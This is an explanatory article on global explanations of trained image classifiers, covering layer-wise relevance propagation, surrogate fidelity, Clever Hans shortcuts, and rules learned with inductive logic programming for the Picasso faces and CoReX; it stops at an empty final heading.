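# Global explanations of trained models: logical rules, class prototypes and clustered relevance maps

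## What a global explanation of a trained model is

A global explanation summarises how a trained machine-learning model behaves over a whole class of inputs or a whole dataset. A local explanation accounts for a single answer, such as why the model labelled a particular photograph a ship. People want both kinds because training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs are right, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by looking at those values.

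*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) names three ways to build a global explanation. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces a set of logical rules for a class from positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge. For example, the rules might define a teapot as an item with a spout on its side, a handle, and a lid on top. Prototypes are real or constructed examples that stand for a class. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the local explanations of many inputs, so that each group shows one of the ways the model reaches the same answer.

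### Classifiers, layers and the trouble with averages

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. For a yes-or-no question (ship or no ship) one number is enough, with scores above zero counting as yes. A neural network computes that number in layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron multiplies the numbers coming from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $g$:

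$$a_j = g\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The result, $a_j$, is the neuron's activation. A common choice for $g$, the rectifier, leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The bottom layer holds the pixels of the image and the top layer holds the score. Training sets the weights and biases. Networks for images may have from eight to more than a hundred such layers.

Without the nonlinearity $g$, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum and need little explanation. In a linear classifier, each feature has the same weight for every input, so the list of weights is already a global explanation. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how nonlinear models differ, using the standard task of classifying iris species. Its linear classifier uses sepal width for every flower,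 while its nonlinear one uses combinations of sepal width and sepal length that change from flower to flower.

The same thing happens with photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a relevance map for each of several ship images. A relevance map gives every pixel a score for how much it contributed to the network's answer, and is called a heatmap when drawn in colour. Most of the relevance was on the wheelhouse for some ships and on the sails or the bow for others.

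Averaging these local explanations fails to produce a global one because it hides how they differ. Suppose three ship photographs each receive a score of 9, all of it from the wheelhouse in the first, the sails in the second and the bow in the third. On average, each part contributes 3. A network that took 3 from each part in every photograph would have the same average, so the average does not show whether the network recognises ships in one way or three. With real pixels the result is worse, since a wheelhouse or a bow appears in different places in different photographs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the heatmaps for ships, the most relevant region was the centre of the image, which reveals almost nothing about the network because people tend to centre ships when they photograph them.

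Many global methods report averages. The textbook chapter *Global Model-Agnostic Methods* defines global methods as those that describe a model's average behaviour. Averages are useful for some purposes, such as finding the overall effect of age on a predicted risk, but not for finding decision strategies, the recurring patterns of evidence on which a model bases its answers for different groups of inputs. A method has to separate these strategies before averaging.

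### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The relevance maps for the ships came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. LRP starts from the score at the top of the network and sends it back down. At each neuron it divides the relevance that has arrived there among the neurons that fed it, and it goes on doing so until it reaches the pixels. The rule for one step is

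$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the upper layer, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ in the lower layer contributes to neuron $j$, usually its activation times the connecting weight, $a_i w_{ij}$. The denominator sums the contributions of all the neurons that feed $j$, so the fraction is neuron $i$'s share of the total input to $j$. The outer sum adds up the relevance that neuron $i$ receives from all the upper neurons it feeds.

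For example, an output neuron with no bias might have two neurons below it, with activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 4 and 2. They contribute 2 × 4 = 8 and 1 × 2 = 2, so the output is 10. When relevance is passed back down, the first neuron receives eight tenths of 10, which is 8, and the second receives two tenths, which is 2. If the upper neuron were instead in the middle of the network and had a relevance of 5, the same fractions would give 4 and 1.

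Nothing gets lost on the way, or at least that is the requirement. The relevances in every layer must add up to the output, and so in the end must those of the pixels:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares LRP's conservation requirement to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current that enters a junction also leaves it. Because of this requirement, LRP divides up the score the network actually gave, whereas older sensitivity methods measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed a little.

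Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the output. Suppose the second weight in the example is −2 instead of 2. The contributions are now 8 and −2, and the output is 6. The rule above assigns relevances of 8 and −2, where the negative number marks evidence against the class. A common variant counts only positive contributions and assigns 6 and 0. Dividing the 6 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 4.8 and 1.2, which turns the evidence against the class into evidence for it. All three divisions add up to 6. Bach and colleagues used a division of this last kind to show that a decomposition can satisfy conservation without being unique or meaningful. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy.

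The rule also fails when contributions cancel out. If they are 8 and −8, the denominator is zero, and if they nearly cancel, the shares become enormous. One widely used variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to limit the size of the shares, but a little of the total relevance is then lost. Finzel and colleagues consider the choice of variant crucial to the quality of the result. A heatmap therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as on the network and the image, and any global explanation built from heatmaps depends on that choice too.

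A heatmap also shows only where the evidence lies. A bright patch on the sails does not show whether the network used their shape, their colour or the edge they make against the sky. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) presents a photograph of a dog for which the evidence maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Her maps did not come from LRP, but the same concern applies to maps that do.

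### Surrogate models and fidelity

Another route to a global explanation is to put a readable model beside the unreadable one. A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, a linear formula or a set of rules, that somebody fits to the outputs of the model they want to explain. The surrogate learns to predict the model's answers, right or wrong, and the true labels play no part in judging how well it does so. Its measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which surrogate $g$ and model $f$ agree:

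$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } g(x) = f(x)}{\text{number of inputs}}$$

Suppose a model classifies ten images, five of ships and five of other things. It labels all five ships correctly but also labels a lighthouse as a ship, so its accuracy is 9 out of 10. A surrogate with the rule "a ship is something with a hull" labels all ten correctly, but it agrees with the model on only nine, so its fidelity is 9 out of 10. The surrogate fails to explain the model's label for the lighthouse, which is the model's only mistake and probably the one that somebody checking the model would most like to understand.

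In practice, a network and the tree built to explain it can have similar accuracy but make different mistakes. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained network and using its outputs as labels. Across four tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of the test examples. Agreement was lowest on recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of those examples and the tree on 87.6%, but they disagreed on 14.3%. Because the task has two classes, exactly one of them was right in each disagreement, so only the tree was right on a little under 6% of the examples, and only the network on a little under 9%.

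Papers define fidelity differently. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which builds a global explanation out of many local surrogates, defines it as the average gap between the two models' predictions, so lower is better. Here, fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree, so higher is better.

Surrogates can also have the same problem as averaged heatmaps. A single simple model fitted to all inputs may end up "smoothing away distinct regimes" (*Context-Adaptive Inference*, 2026). A surrogate for one small region of the inputs is easier to fit, because a boundary that curves a lot overall may be nearly straight within that region. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) gives this as the motive for local surrogates, but they explain only a few inputs at a time.

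Rudin raises two objections to relying on high fidelity. First, an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user generally cannot tell which cases those are. The second, more fundamental objection is that a surrogate can give the same answers as the model but use different features, and so misrepresent how the model reached them.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the linear model may have used race to compensate for its poor fit. She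 claims only that COMPAS may not depend on race. Because the program is secret, agreement between its outputs and the linear model's cannot settle whether it does.

Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations". That seems about right for a surrogate. It fits LRP less well, because LRP uses the model's own weights and activations, whether or not its rule for dividing the score is a good one.

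### The horse that could not count

Hans, a horse in Berlin, is a well-known example of the difference between right answers and right reasons. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had apparently taught him to read, spell and do arithmetic, and Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission that included a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers investigated and found no trickery.

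The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that explained it, which he reports in *Clever Hans*. He and his colleagues held up cards with numbers on them and asked the horse to tap the number shown. Hans was right 98% of the time in the 42 trials where the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of the time in the 49 trials where nobody present had seen the card. They then tested him with large blinders. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, and in two of the 35 where he certainly could not. After setting a problem, a questioner would bend forward slightly to watch the hoof. At the correct number, the questioner gave a small upward jerk of the head without intending to or noticing it, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw it.

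Similarly, a model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gets right answers by relying on a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer in the data. Such a feature is an artefact, an unintended property of the data that a model can exploit. Lapuschkin and colleagues made famous the case of a classifier that recognised many horse photographs by a source tag in the corner. Test accuracy does not reveal this behaviour as long as the test images come from the same collection and have the same tags, just as Hans's record did not reveal his method as long as the questioner knew the answer. The problem appears when the model is given images without the tag.

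Pfungst could not have exposed Hans by watching him get answers right, however often. He had to separate the cue from the correct answer and see which one the horse followed. Similarly, a heatmap can point to a suspicious feature, but to test whether the model relies on it, we have to remove the feature, or add it where it does not belong, and see whether the answer changes.

Even then, a person has to decide that the feature is the wrong one, because the weights don't distinguish legitimate features, such as a horse's mane, from spurious ones, such as a source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues observe that connecting horses with source tags is entirely valid in the world as their image collection portrays it.

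### Is it the model or the data?

A global explanation can seem to describe the model while mostly describing the data. One way to check is to imagine training a completely different model on the same images. If the summary would stay the same, it describes the data. One example is a set of typical ship photographs, chosen because they resemble many other ship photographs. Another is the finding that a certain share of horse pictures have a source tag, which shows that a model could exploit the tag but not whether any model does. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same collection, and only one of them depended on the tag.

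At the other extreme, a summary comes from the model alone, so a change of data would not affect it. The weights of a linear classifier are the clearest example, since they apply to every possible input.

Unlike both of these sorts, most global explanations summarise the model's behaviour on a particular collection of inputs, and they change if either the model or the collection does. If a collection contains no sailing ships, no summary of the model's behaviour on it will include a strategy for sails, however well the network handles them. A fidelity score of 95% on one test set likewise guarantees nothing about inputs of another kind. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN went some way beyond the training data by generating new inputs and querying the network on those as well. But it drew each feature's value separately from the values that feature took in the training data, so some generated inputs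 may have combined features in ways that never occur in practice, and the network's outputs for such inputs are of doubtful interest.

Relevance maps depend on both the model and the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues apply SpRAy to heatmaps rather than images because they want to group the model's behaviour. But each contribution $z_{ij}$ is the product of a weight, which belongs to the model, and an activation, which depends on the image. Two heatmaps can therefore differ because the network used different evidence, or only because the same bow was on the left in one photograph and on the right in the other.

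## Logical rules learned from a face classifier

A heatmap assigns relevance to particular pixels, so it changes when the same face appears further to the left, while a statement such as "the nose is above the mouth" stays true wherever the face is. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules made of such statements from examples. If the examples are labelled with a network's predictions, the rules become a surrogate model of that network and describe a whole class instead of one picture.

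### Facts, rules and two conditions

ILP rules usually follow the notation of the programming language Prolog. A predicate names a property or a relation and has a fixed number of places for the things it applies to. For example, `smiling(f1)` means that image f1 shows a smile, and `top_of(n1, m1)` means that part n1 is above part m1. Statements like these, about particular things, are facts. A rule, or clause, has a head on the left and a body of conditions on the right:

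```
face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, nose).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Capital letters are variables, which can stand for anything. Under this rather poor rule, any image F counts as a face if it contains some part A and A is a nose.

A variable has to stand for the same thing throughout a rule. A standard exercise in the field is to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by their cars. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018) uses the rule that a train is eastbound if it has a car that is both short and closed. It then rewrites the rule to require two separate yes-or-no features, "has a short car" and "has a closed car". The two versions are not equivalent, because a train with a short open car and a long closed one has both features but does not satisfy the original rule. A table of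 separate features does not record whether both properties belong to the same car, which the shared variable in the original rule required.

An ILP system takes sets of background knowledge $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$, and searches for a hypothesis $H$, which is a set of rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, illustrate this with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Alice and Bob are Lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. The rule that a person is happy if they build Lego for a living and enjoy it fits all four. The background knowledge doesn't need to include the fact that Bob does not enjoy Lego, because ILP usually makes the closed-world assumption that anything that doesn't follow from the facts and rules is false.

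Formally, the hypothesis has to meet two conditions:

$$H \cup B \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+ \qquad\qquad H \cup B \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

The symbol $\models$ means "logically entails". The rules and the background knowledge together must entail every positive example (completeness) and no negative example (consistency). Real data contain errors, so systems look for rules that entail as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

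A rule that classified everybody as happy would meet only the first condition, and an empty hypothesis would meet only the second. The single fact "Alice is happy" would meet both, but it would be useless for predicting anyone else's happiness. The two conditions therefore do not guarantee generalisation, which has to come from the way the system searches for a hypothesis.

### How Aleph finds a rule

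Aleph, one of the most popular ILP systems, builds its hypothesis one rule at a time:

1. Pick a positive example that no rule covers yet. If there is none, stop.
2. Build the most specific rule that covers this example, known as the bottom clause.
3. Among the rules more general than the bottom clause, find the one with the best score.
4. Add that rule to the hypothesis, cross off all the positive examples it covers, and return to step 1.

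The bottom clause collects everything that the background knowledge implies about the chosen example. Cropper and Dumančić show this for a red square. The background knowledge also contains a blue triangle and two general rules, that squares are rectangles and that rectangles are polygons. The bottom clause for the red square is

```
pos(A) :- red(A), square(A), rectangle(A), polygon(A).
```

"Blue" and "triangle" do not appear because they are not true of this example. Any rule that requires blue fails to cover the red square, so Aleph can skip all such rules without testing them. The user limits the search further with mode declarations, which specify the predicates that may appear in a rule and where they may take variables or constants. Without such limits, a bottom clause can be infinitely long.

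In step 3, Aleph starts with the most general rule, which has no conditions and so covers everything. It then adds conditions from the bottom clause, trying shorter rules before longer ones. The default score of a rule is $P - N$, where $P$ is the number of positive examples it covers and $N$ the number of negative ones. According to *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (Rabold, 2024), if Aleph finds no acceptable rule, it adds the example itself to the hypothesis, which amounts to memorising it. Cropper and Dumančić warn that Aleph has many parameters, which can greatly influence the result and which even experts find hard to choose well.

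### Two faces and two scrambled faces

Suppose four images each contain an eye, a nose and a mouth, stacked one above another. Two are correct faces and two are scrambled:

| Image | Label | Top | Middle | Bottom | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | face | eye | nose | mouth | yes |
| f2 | face | eye | nose | mouth | no |
| f3 | not a face | eye | mouth | nose | yes |
| f4 | not a face | mouth | eye | nose | no |

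The background knowledge lists these arrangements as facts. For f1 it includes `contains(f1, n1)`, `isa(n1, nose)`, `top_of(n1, m1)` and `smiling(f1)`. Aleph picks f1 as its first example, and the bottom clause takes in all of this: the three parts, the order they come in, and the smile. The search then scores more general rules built from these conditions:

| Condition | Faces covered | Scrambled faces covered | Score |
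|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| the image is smiling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| an eye is above a nose | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| an eye is above a mouth | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a nose is above a mouth | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last condition wins, and the rule is

```
face(F) :- contains(F, N), contains(F, M),
           isa(N, nose), isa(M, mouth), top_of(N, M).
```

It covers f1 and f2, so Aleph crosses both off and stops.

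The rule depends heavily on which scrambled faces Aleph received. Three parts can be stacked in six orders, and this rule also accepts two wrong ones, nose–eye–mouth and nose–mouth–eye. If the negative examples had included all five wrong orders, Aleph would have needed another condition, such as that something is above the nose. But at least two other rules of the same length would then fit just as well: "an eye is above a nose, and the nose is above something" and "an eye is above something, which is above a mouth". The choice among these rules would depend on the order of the search, so if Aleph returned the one that does not mention eyes, we could not conclude that eyes matter less than noses and mouths.

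### From single decisions to whole classes

Researchers used ILP to extract rules from neural networks well before they applied it to photographs. Lehmann's *Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* describes work from around 2005 that treated rule extraction as an ILP problem and tried several ILP systems on it. A parallel line of the same work extracted propositional programs, which have no variables and so cannot describe relations between parts.

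Srinivasan and colleagues worked with deep relational machines, networks whose inputs are logical features, such as whether a molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. They point out a trade-off in explaining a whole network with one set of rules. Rules that copy the network exactly may be no easier to understand than the network, while rules that only approximate it may be inaccurate because the available predicates are inadequate. They chose to explain single predictions, with rules that only have to match the network for that input and others close to it.

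Photographs pose an extra problem because they consist of pixels, with no predicates attached. *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2018) combined Aleph with LIME, a local method that hides patches of an image and fits a linear model to the network's changing scores. Their system, LIME-Aleph, at first relied on visual concepts that they had defined by hand. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) extended it to extract colours and positions automatically. The extended version swaps two patches and runs the network again, instead of hiding patches.

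They tested the extended system on small images of coloured squares, with a network trained to detect whether a green square was to the left of a blue one. The network gave one image a score of about 90%. LIME-Aleph swapped pairs of patches in this image and labelled each new image positive if its score was still at least 80%, and negative otherwise. This gave three positive examples, including the original, and four negative ones. Aleph learned a single rule from these seven examples, in which a green square is to the left of a blue one. For a second image, it learned a rule with a different structure but the same meaning.

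The explanation was local, since all seven examples came from one picture. But the system tested each relation by reversing it and recording what the network did.

### The Picasso faces

In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) wanted rules for a whole network, and they built the Picasso dataset, in which the right answer depends on how the parts of a face are arranged. They started with frontal photographs from the FASSEG collection, which includes masks marking the eyes, nose and mouth. They cut these features out, covered the gaps with a skin-like texture, and pasted cut-out features back at the original positions, either in the correct arrangement or mixed up.

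The correct faces are collages too. If only the scrambled faces had been collages, a network could have separated the classes by the pasted edges, the kind of artefact that leads to Clever Hans behaviour. Rabold adds that every image has two eyes, one nose and one mouth, and that the team made sure a scrambled face differed from a correct one by more than a swap of the two eyes. A network therefore cannot succeed by checking which parts are present. If the eyes are interchangeable, the four parts can be arranged in 12 ways (4!/2!), one correct and eleven wrong.

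The team used three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, which had already learned general visual features from the ImageNet collection. They trained the later layers of each for one pass through 18,002 Picasso images, half of them correct faces. Each network then correctly classified more than 99% of 1,998 test images, 999 from each class.

To write facts about a nose, somebody first has to find out where in the network information about noses is. A convolutional network, the type used here, keeps a coarse map of the image in many of its layers. Each position on the map has a list of activations, which together with those of neighbouring positions form a vector $v$. The researchers looked for a concept vector $v_c$ and a threshold $t_c$ such that

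$$v_c \cdot v > t_c$$

holds where the concept is present and fails elsewhere. In other words, they trained a small linear classifier that reads "nose here" or "no nose here" from the network's own activations. They did this separately for noses, mouths and eyes, with 452 images for training and validation and 48 for testing, each with masks showing where the parts really were. Separate runs gave different vectors for the same concept, so they trained fifteen classifiers for each concept and layer and averaged them.

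These detectors located the parts only roughly. The researchers scored them by dividing the area shared by the detected and true regions by their combined area, so two regions of equal size that overlap by half score one third. The best layers scored from 0.23 for noses in AlexNet to 0.35 for eyes in VGG16. The researchers attributed the low scores partly to the low resolution of the maps. Rough regions may be enough, since the next step uses only their centres.

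### From pixels to facts to a rule

For the nose and the mouth, the method keeps the largest detected region and takes the centre of the box around it as the part's position. For the eyes, it keeps the two largest regions. One part counts as above another if it is higher and the horizontal distance between their positions is at most twice the vertical distance. "Left of" is defined the same way, with the horizontal and vertical directions exchanged.

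For example, an eye might be at column 80 and row 90 of an image, counting rows from the top, with the nose at (112, 128) and the mouth at (112, 164). The nose is 32 columns across and 38 rows down from the eye. The eye counts as above the nose because 32 is less than 2 × 38, and as left of it because 38 is less than 2 × 32. The mouth is 32 columns across and 74 rows down from the eye. The eye counts as above the mouth but not left of it, because 74 is more than 2 × 32. The background knowledge contains facts such as `top_of(e1, n1)` and `left_of(e1, n1)`. It omits "below" and "right of", which are the same relations in reverse.

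The labels came from the network, so a scrambled image that it classified as a face became a positive example, and a good rule had to cover it. Rabold and colleagues chose 100 of the 1,998 test images for Aleph, taking for each class the 50 that the network assigned to it with scores closest to the threshold of 0.5. They wanted examples that would show where the network separates the classes. But some of the chosen images had scores of 0 and 1, so the network evidently gave few intermediate scores.

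Aleph learned one rule for each network. For VGG16, with the variables renamed, it was

```
face(F) :- contains(F, N), isa(N, nose), contains(F, M), isa(M, mouth),
           top_of(N, M), contains(F, C), top_of(C, N).
```

An image is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and something else above the nose. The researchers then applied the rules to 1,998 test images, again 999 of each class, and compared the results with the networks' answers. The number of disagreements follows from the fidelity:

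| Network | Conditions beyond having a nose and a mouth | Fidelity | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | the nose is above the mouth; something is above the nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | the nose is above the mouth; something is above the nose | 99.75% | 5 |
| AlexNet | something is above and to the left of the nose, and above the mouth | 99.05% | 19 |

The AlexNet rule does not require the nose to be above the mouth. In ordinary English, it would also fit a face with the nose and mouth swapped, since the left eye would still be above both and to the left of the nose. If the eleven wrong arrangements are equally common, about 90 of the 999 scrambled faces have this swap, and a rule that accepted them all would disagree with the network more than the 19 times recorded. The rule probably detects the swap because of how "left of" is defined. In the example above, the eye is to the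 left of something in the nose's usual place but not of something in the mouth's usual place, which is too far down. A reader who did not know the exact definition would misunderstand the rule.

### Does the rule describe the network or the dataset?

Fidelity above 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because the VGG16 rule is equivalent to the definition the researchers used to build the dataset, as long as the detectors find the parts. Only the correct arrangement, out of the twelve, satisfies the rule. The rule requires something above the nose, so the nose cannot be in an eye's place. It also requires the mouth to be below the nose, so the nose and mouth must both be in their own places, which leaves the two upper places for the eyes.

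Any network that solves the task will therefore agree with this rule almost everywhere, whatever it does internally. All three networks were more than 99% accurate, so each made fewer than 20 mistakes on the test images. Someone who had never seen the networks could have written down the definition of a correct face and achieved a fidelity above 99% on the same images. The rules disagree with the networks on 5, 8 and 19 images, so they may well fail on most of the networks' mistakes, and the fidelity scores don't show whether they do. VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 are quite different networks but received the same rule, as we should expect if the rule mostly reflects the data.

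The experiment also does not establish that the networks use relations. The pasted features always go into the four original places, and the photographs are all frontal. A network could give the same answers by checking for a nose in the middle of the face and a mouth near the bottom, without comparing the two. A rule about fixed positions would then describe it more accurately than one about "above". The LIME-Aleph experiments avoided this problem because the researchers placed the coloured squares at random, so no single position indicated the answer. A similar test for the Picasso networks would be to move the parts around the image while preserving their order, and check whether the networks still accepted the faces.

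The rules do contain some information about the networks. A network that checked only whether the mouth was in its proper place would also accept the two scrambled arrangements in which only the nose and an eye have swapped places. Trained on that network's labels, Aleph would probably find a looser rule that covered those two arrangements as well. Aleph found the full definition, which is evidence that the three networks learned the distinction the researchers intended, at least on images like these. Their test accuracy had already shown much the same thing.

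### Relations, absence and "for every"

Rules are most useful where a heatmap would be ambiguous. If a heatmap highlighted the nose and mouth of a Picasso face, the reader could not tell whether the network needed both parts or needed one above the other. Rabold and colleagues compare a tower, whose windows are above each other, with a bungalow, whose windows are side by side. A heatmap that highlights the windows looks much the same for both.

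Absence is even harder to show in a heatmap. If a person does not count as a threat because they are holding a flower and no weapon, a heatmap can mark the flower, but there are no weapon pixels to mark. Negative relevance does not help, because it can also only be assigned to pixels in the image. A logical rule can express the missing weapon with the condition `not holds_weapon(P)`.

Statements about "every" part of something depend on absence too. The researchers' example is a wheel rim that passes inspection because all the blowholes in it, small cavities left by casting, are under half a millimetre wide. In logic this means that no blowhole is larger:

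```
accept(R) :- rim(R), not has_large_blowhole(R).
has_large_blowhole(R) :- contains(R, H), isa(H, blowhole), large(H).
```

A heatmap can highlight every blowhole on the rim, and an inspector would probably think the blowholes were a reason to reject it.

Rules that only check attributes, such as "has windows" and "has a red roof", share some of the limitations of heatmaps. Rabold notes that earlier systems for explaining models with if-then rules used only this kind of rule and were no more expressive than an ordinary decision tree. Adding relations to the table takes a column for each relation between each ordered pair of parts, so with two relations, four parts need 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 columns and ten parts need 180. These columns also work only if every image has the same parts, so that "the third window" always means something, whereas a rule with variables applies to any number of windows.

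The argument so far concerns what the language of rules can express, and the Picasso experiment supports only part of it, because the learned rules use relations but contain no negation and no "every". A learning system may also be unable to find rules that its language can express. For example, Rabold and colleagues mention a circle of stones that grow steadily larger. Describing such a circle for any number of stones takes a recursive rule, and Cropper and Dumančić report that Aleph struggles to learn recursive rules. Aleph also doesn't invent predicates, so someone would have to define `has_large_blowhole` before it could appear in a rule.

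Negation also depends on good detectors. Under the closed-world assumption, a blowhole that the detector misses is treated as absent, so a rim with one large undetected blowhole satisfies the rule above. If the network correctly rejects that rim, the rule will seem to describe the network poorly, even though the error is in the detector.

### Concepts that somebody has to supply

A rule can use only the concepts and relations that people supply. For the Picasso faces, these were "eye", "nose" and "mouth", with "above" and "left of" and their opposites. No rule could have included skin texture, the outline of the head or the edges of the pasted patches, even if one of the networks had relied on them. In *Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming*, a master's thesis on the earlier local system, Rabold (2018) had already noted that understandable rules need predicates that people understand,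 and so built a tool for annotating images by hand. In the Picasso experiment, the detectors annotated new images, but they had been trained on masks for three concepts that people had chosen.

If a detector can find noses in a layer, that layer contains information about noses, but later layers may not use it to reach the answer. The researchers tried various layers and reported the ones where each concept was easiest to detect, which may not be the ones where it matters most.

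A missing concept reduces fidelity only if it changes the network's outputs on the test images. Suppose every correct face in the dataset had a small watermark, and the network relied on the watermark alone. Given the network's labels and the facts about eyes, noses and mouths, Aleph would learn that a face has a nose above a mouth and something above the nose. Fidelity would be close to 100%, but the explanation would be completely wrong about how the network works. Only somebody who already suspected the watermark would think to add it to the list of concepts, and even then Aleph would have two rules that fit equally well and might return either.

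Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their concepts covered the features the networks used, and they suggest two remedies. One is to supply many more concepts and let ILP discard the irrelevant ones. This reduces the chance of missing an important concept, but it does not help to choose between concepts that always occur together. The other is to let an algorithm discover concepts inside the network, though people may find those concepts harder to interpret. CoReX, a later method, uses relevance scores to select concepts that matter to the network's answer before ILP learns any rules.

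## Rules over concepts the network itself finds relevant

CoReX, short for "concept- and relation-based explainer", takes its concepts from the network instead of from people. Finzel and colleagues pick out the parts of the network that contributed most to its answers, locate those contributions in each image, and have an ILP system learn rules about how they are arranged. People may name the concepts afterwards.

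### One filter at a time

In CoReX, each concept is a filter, a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input. This produces a map of activations that are high wherever the input matches a certain pattern. The experiments use VGG16, which has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, and ResNet50, which has 2,048.

An ordinary relevance map blends the filters together. Each pixel's relevance is the sum of what reached it through all of them, and the sum does not show which filter contributed what. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), by Achtibat and colleagues, introduced a way to separate them. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is LRP with one extra factor. For a chosen filter $c$, the step down from the layer that contains it is

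$$R_i(x \mid c) = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to filter $c$ and 0 otherwise. Relevance that arrives at any other filter stops there, and the chosen filter's share continues down to the pixels by the usual rule.

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 10, of which LRP assigns 6 to filter A and 4 to filter B. Filter A passes 5 to the left half of the image and 1 to the right half, while filter B passes 1 to the left and 3 to the right. The LRP map therefore has 6 on the left and 4 on the right. CRP produces a separate map for each filter, (5, 1) for A and (1, 3) for B, and the two add up to the LRP map. Each filter's total, 6 for A and 4 for B, measures how much it contributed to the score. A filter that counts against the class has a negative total.

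Achtibat and colleagues assume that each filter encodes one concept, because its weights are the same for every image. Fixed weights guarantee that the filter performs the same calculation every time, but the result may not correspond to a single nameable concept. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, cite earlier work suggesting that one filter may learn several concepts.

### A rule for teapots that face right

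CoReX turns filters into rules in five steps:

1. Run the network on a set of images and record its answers, right or wrong, as the labels.
2. For each image, use CRP to compute the relevance of every filter in the last convolutional layer, and keep the filters above a threshold. The threshold is a quantile of the relevance values, so it adapts to the dataset.
3. Draw a polygon around the pixels where each remaining filter has its relevance.
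4. Record the spatial relations between the polygons. One polygon is above or to the right of another if its centre is. Other predicates cover compass directions, overlap, containment and distance.
5. Give the labels and the facts to Aleph, and translate the rules it learns into ordinary sentences with a template.

The running example of Finzel and colleagues is a rule that separates teapots from vases:

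```
is_class(A) :-
    right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
```

Under one rule, image A shows a teapot if a spout is to the right of a handle and both have positive relevance. Aleph's output identifies concepts only by number, as in "teapot, if concept 30 is right of concept 9". To name a filter, a person looks at the images in which it had the most relevance and judges what the highlighted regions have in common.

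The rule requires the spout to be to the right of the handle, so it holds only for teapots that face right. In an image 224 pixels wide, for example, the spout might be centred at column 170 and the handle at column 50. Mirroring the image moves the spout to column 54 and the handle to column 174, so the rule fails, although the object is still a teapot. Finzel and colleagues accept this and treat the rule as a description of one group of teapots, with other rules covering the rest. The most widely applicable rule covered 97 of the 161 images that the network labelled as teapots, and it used "above", which mirroring does not affect.

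It is less clear whether the network itself relies on the left-right order. Most vases have no spout, so a spout alone might be enough. The notation probably makes relations more likely to appear in the rules, because `right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle))` counts as a single condition even though it requires a spout, a handle and a certain arrangement. Aleph tries shorter rules first, and a relation between two filters adds no more length to a rule than the presence of one filter. Running the network on mirrored photographs would show whether its output depends on the order.

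### Fidelity on the images the rules came from

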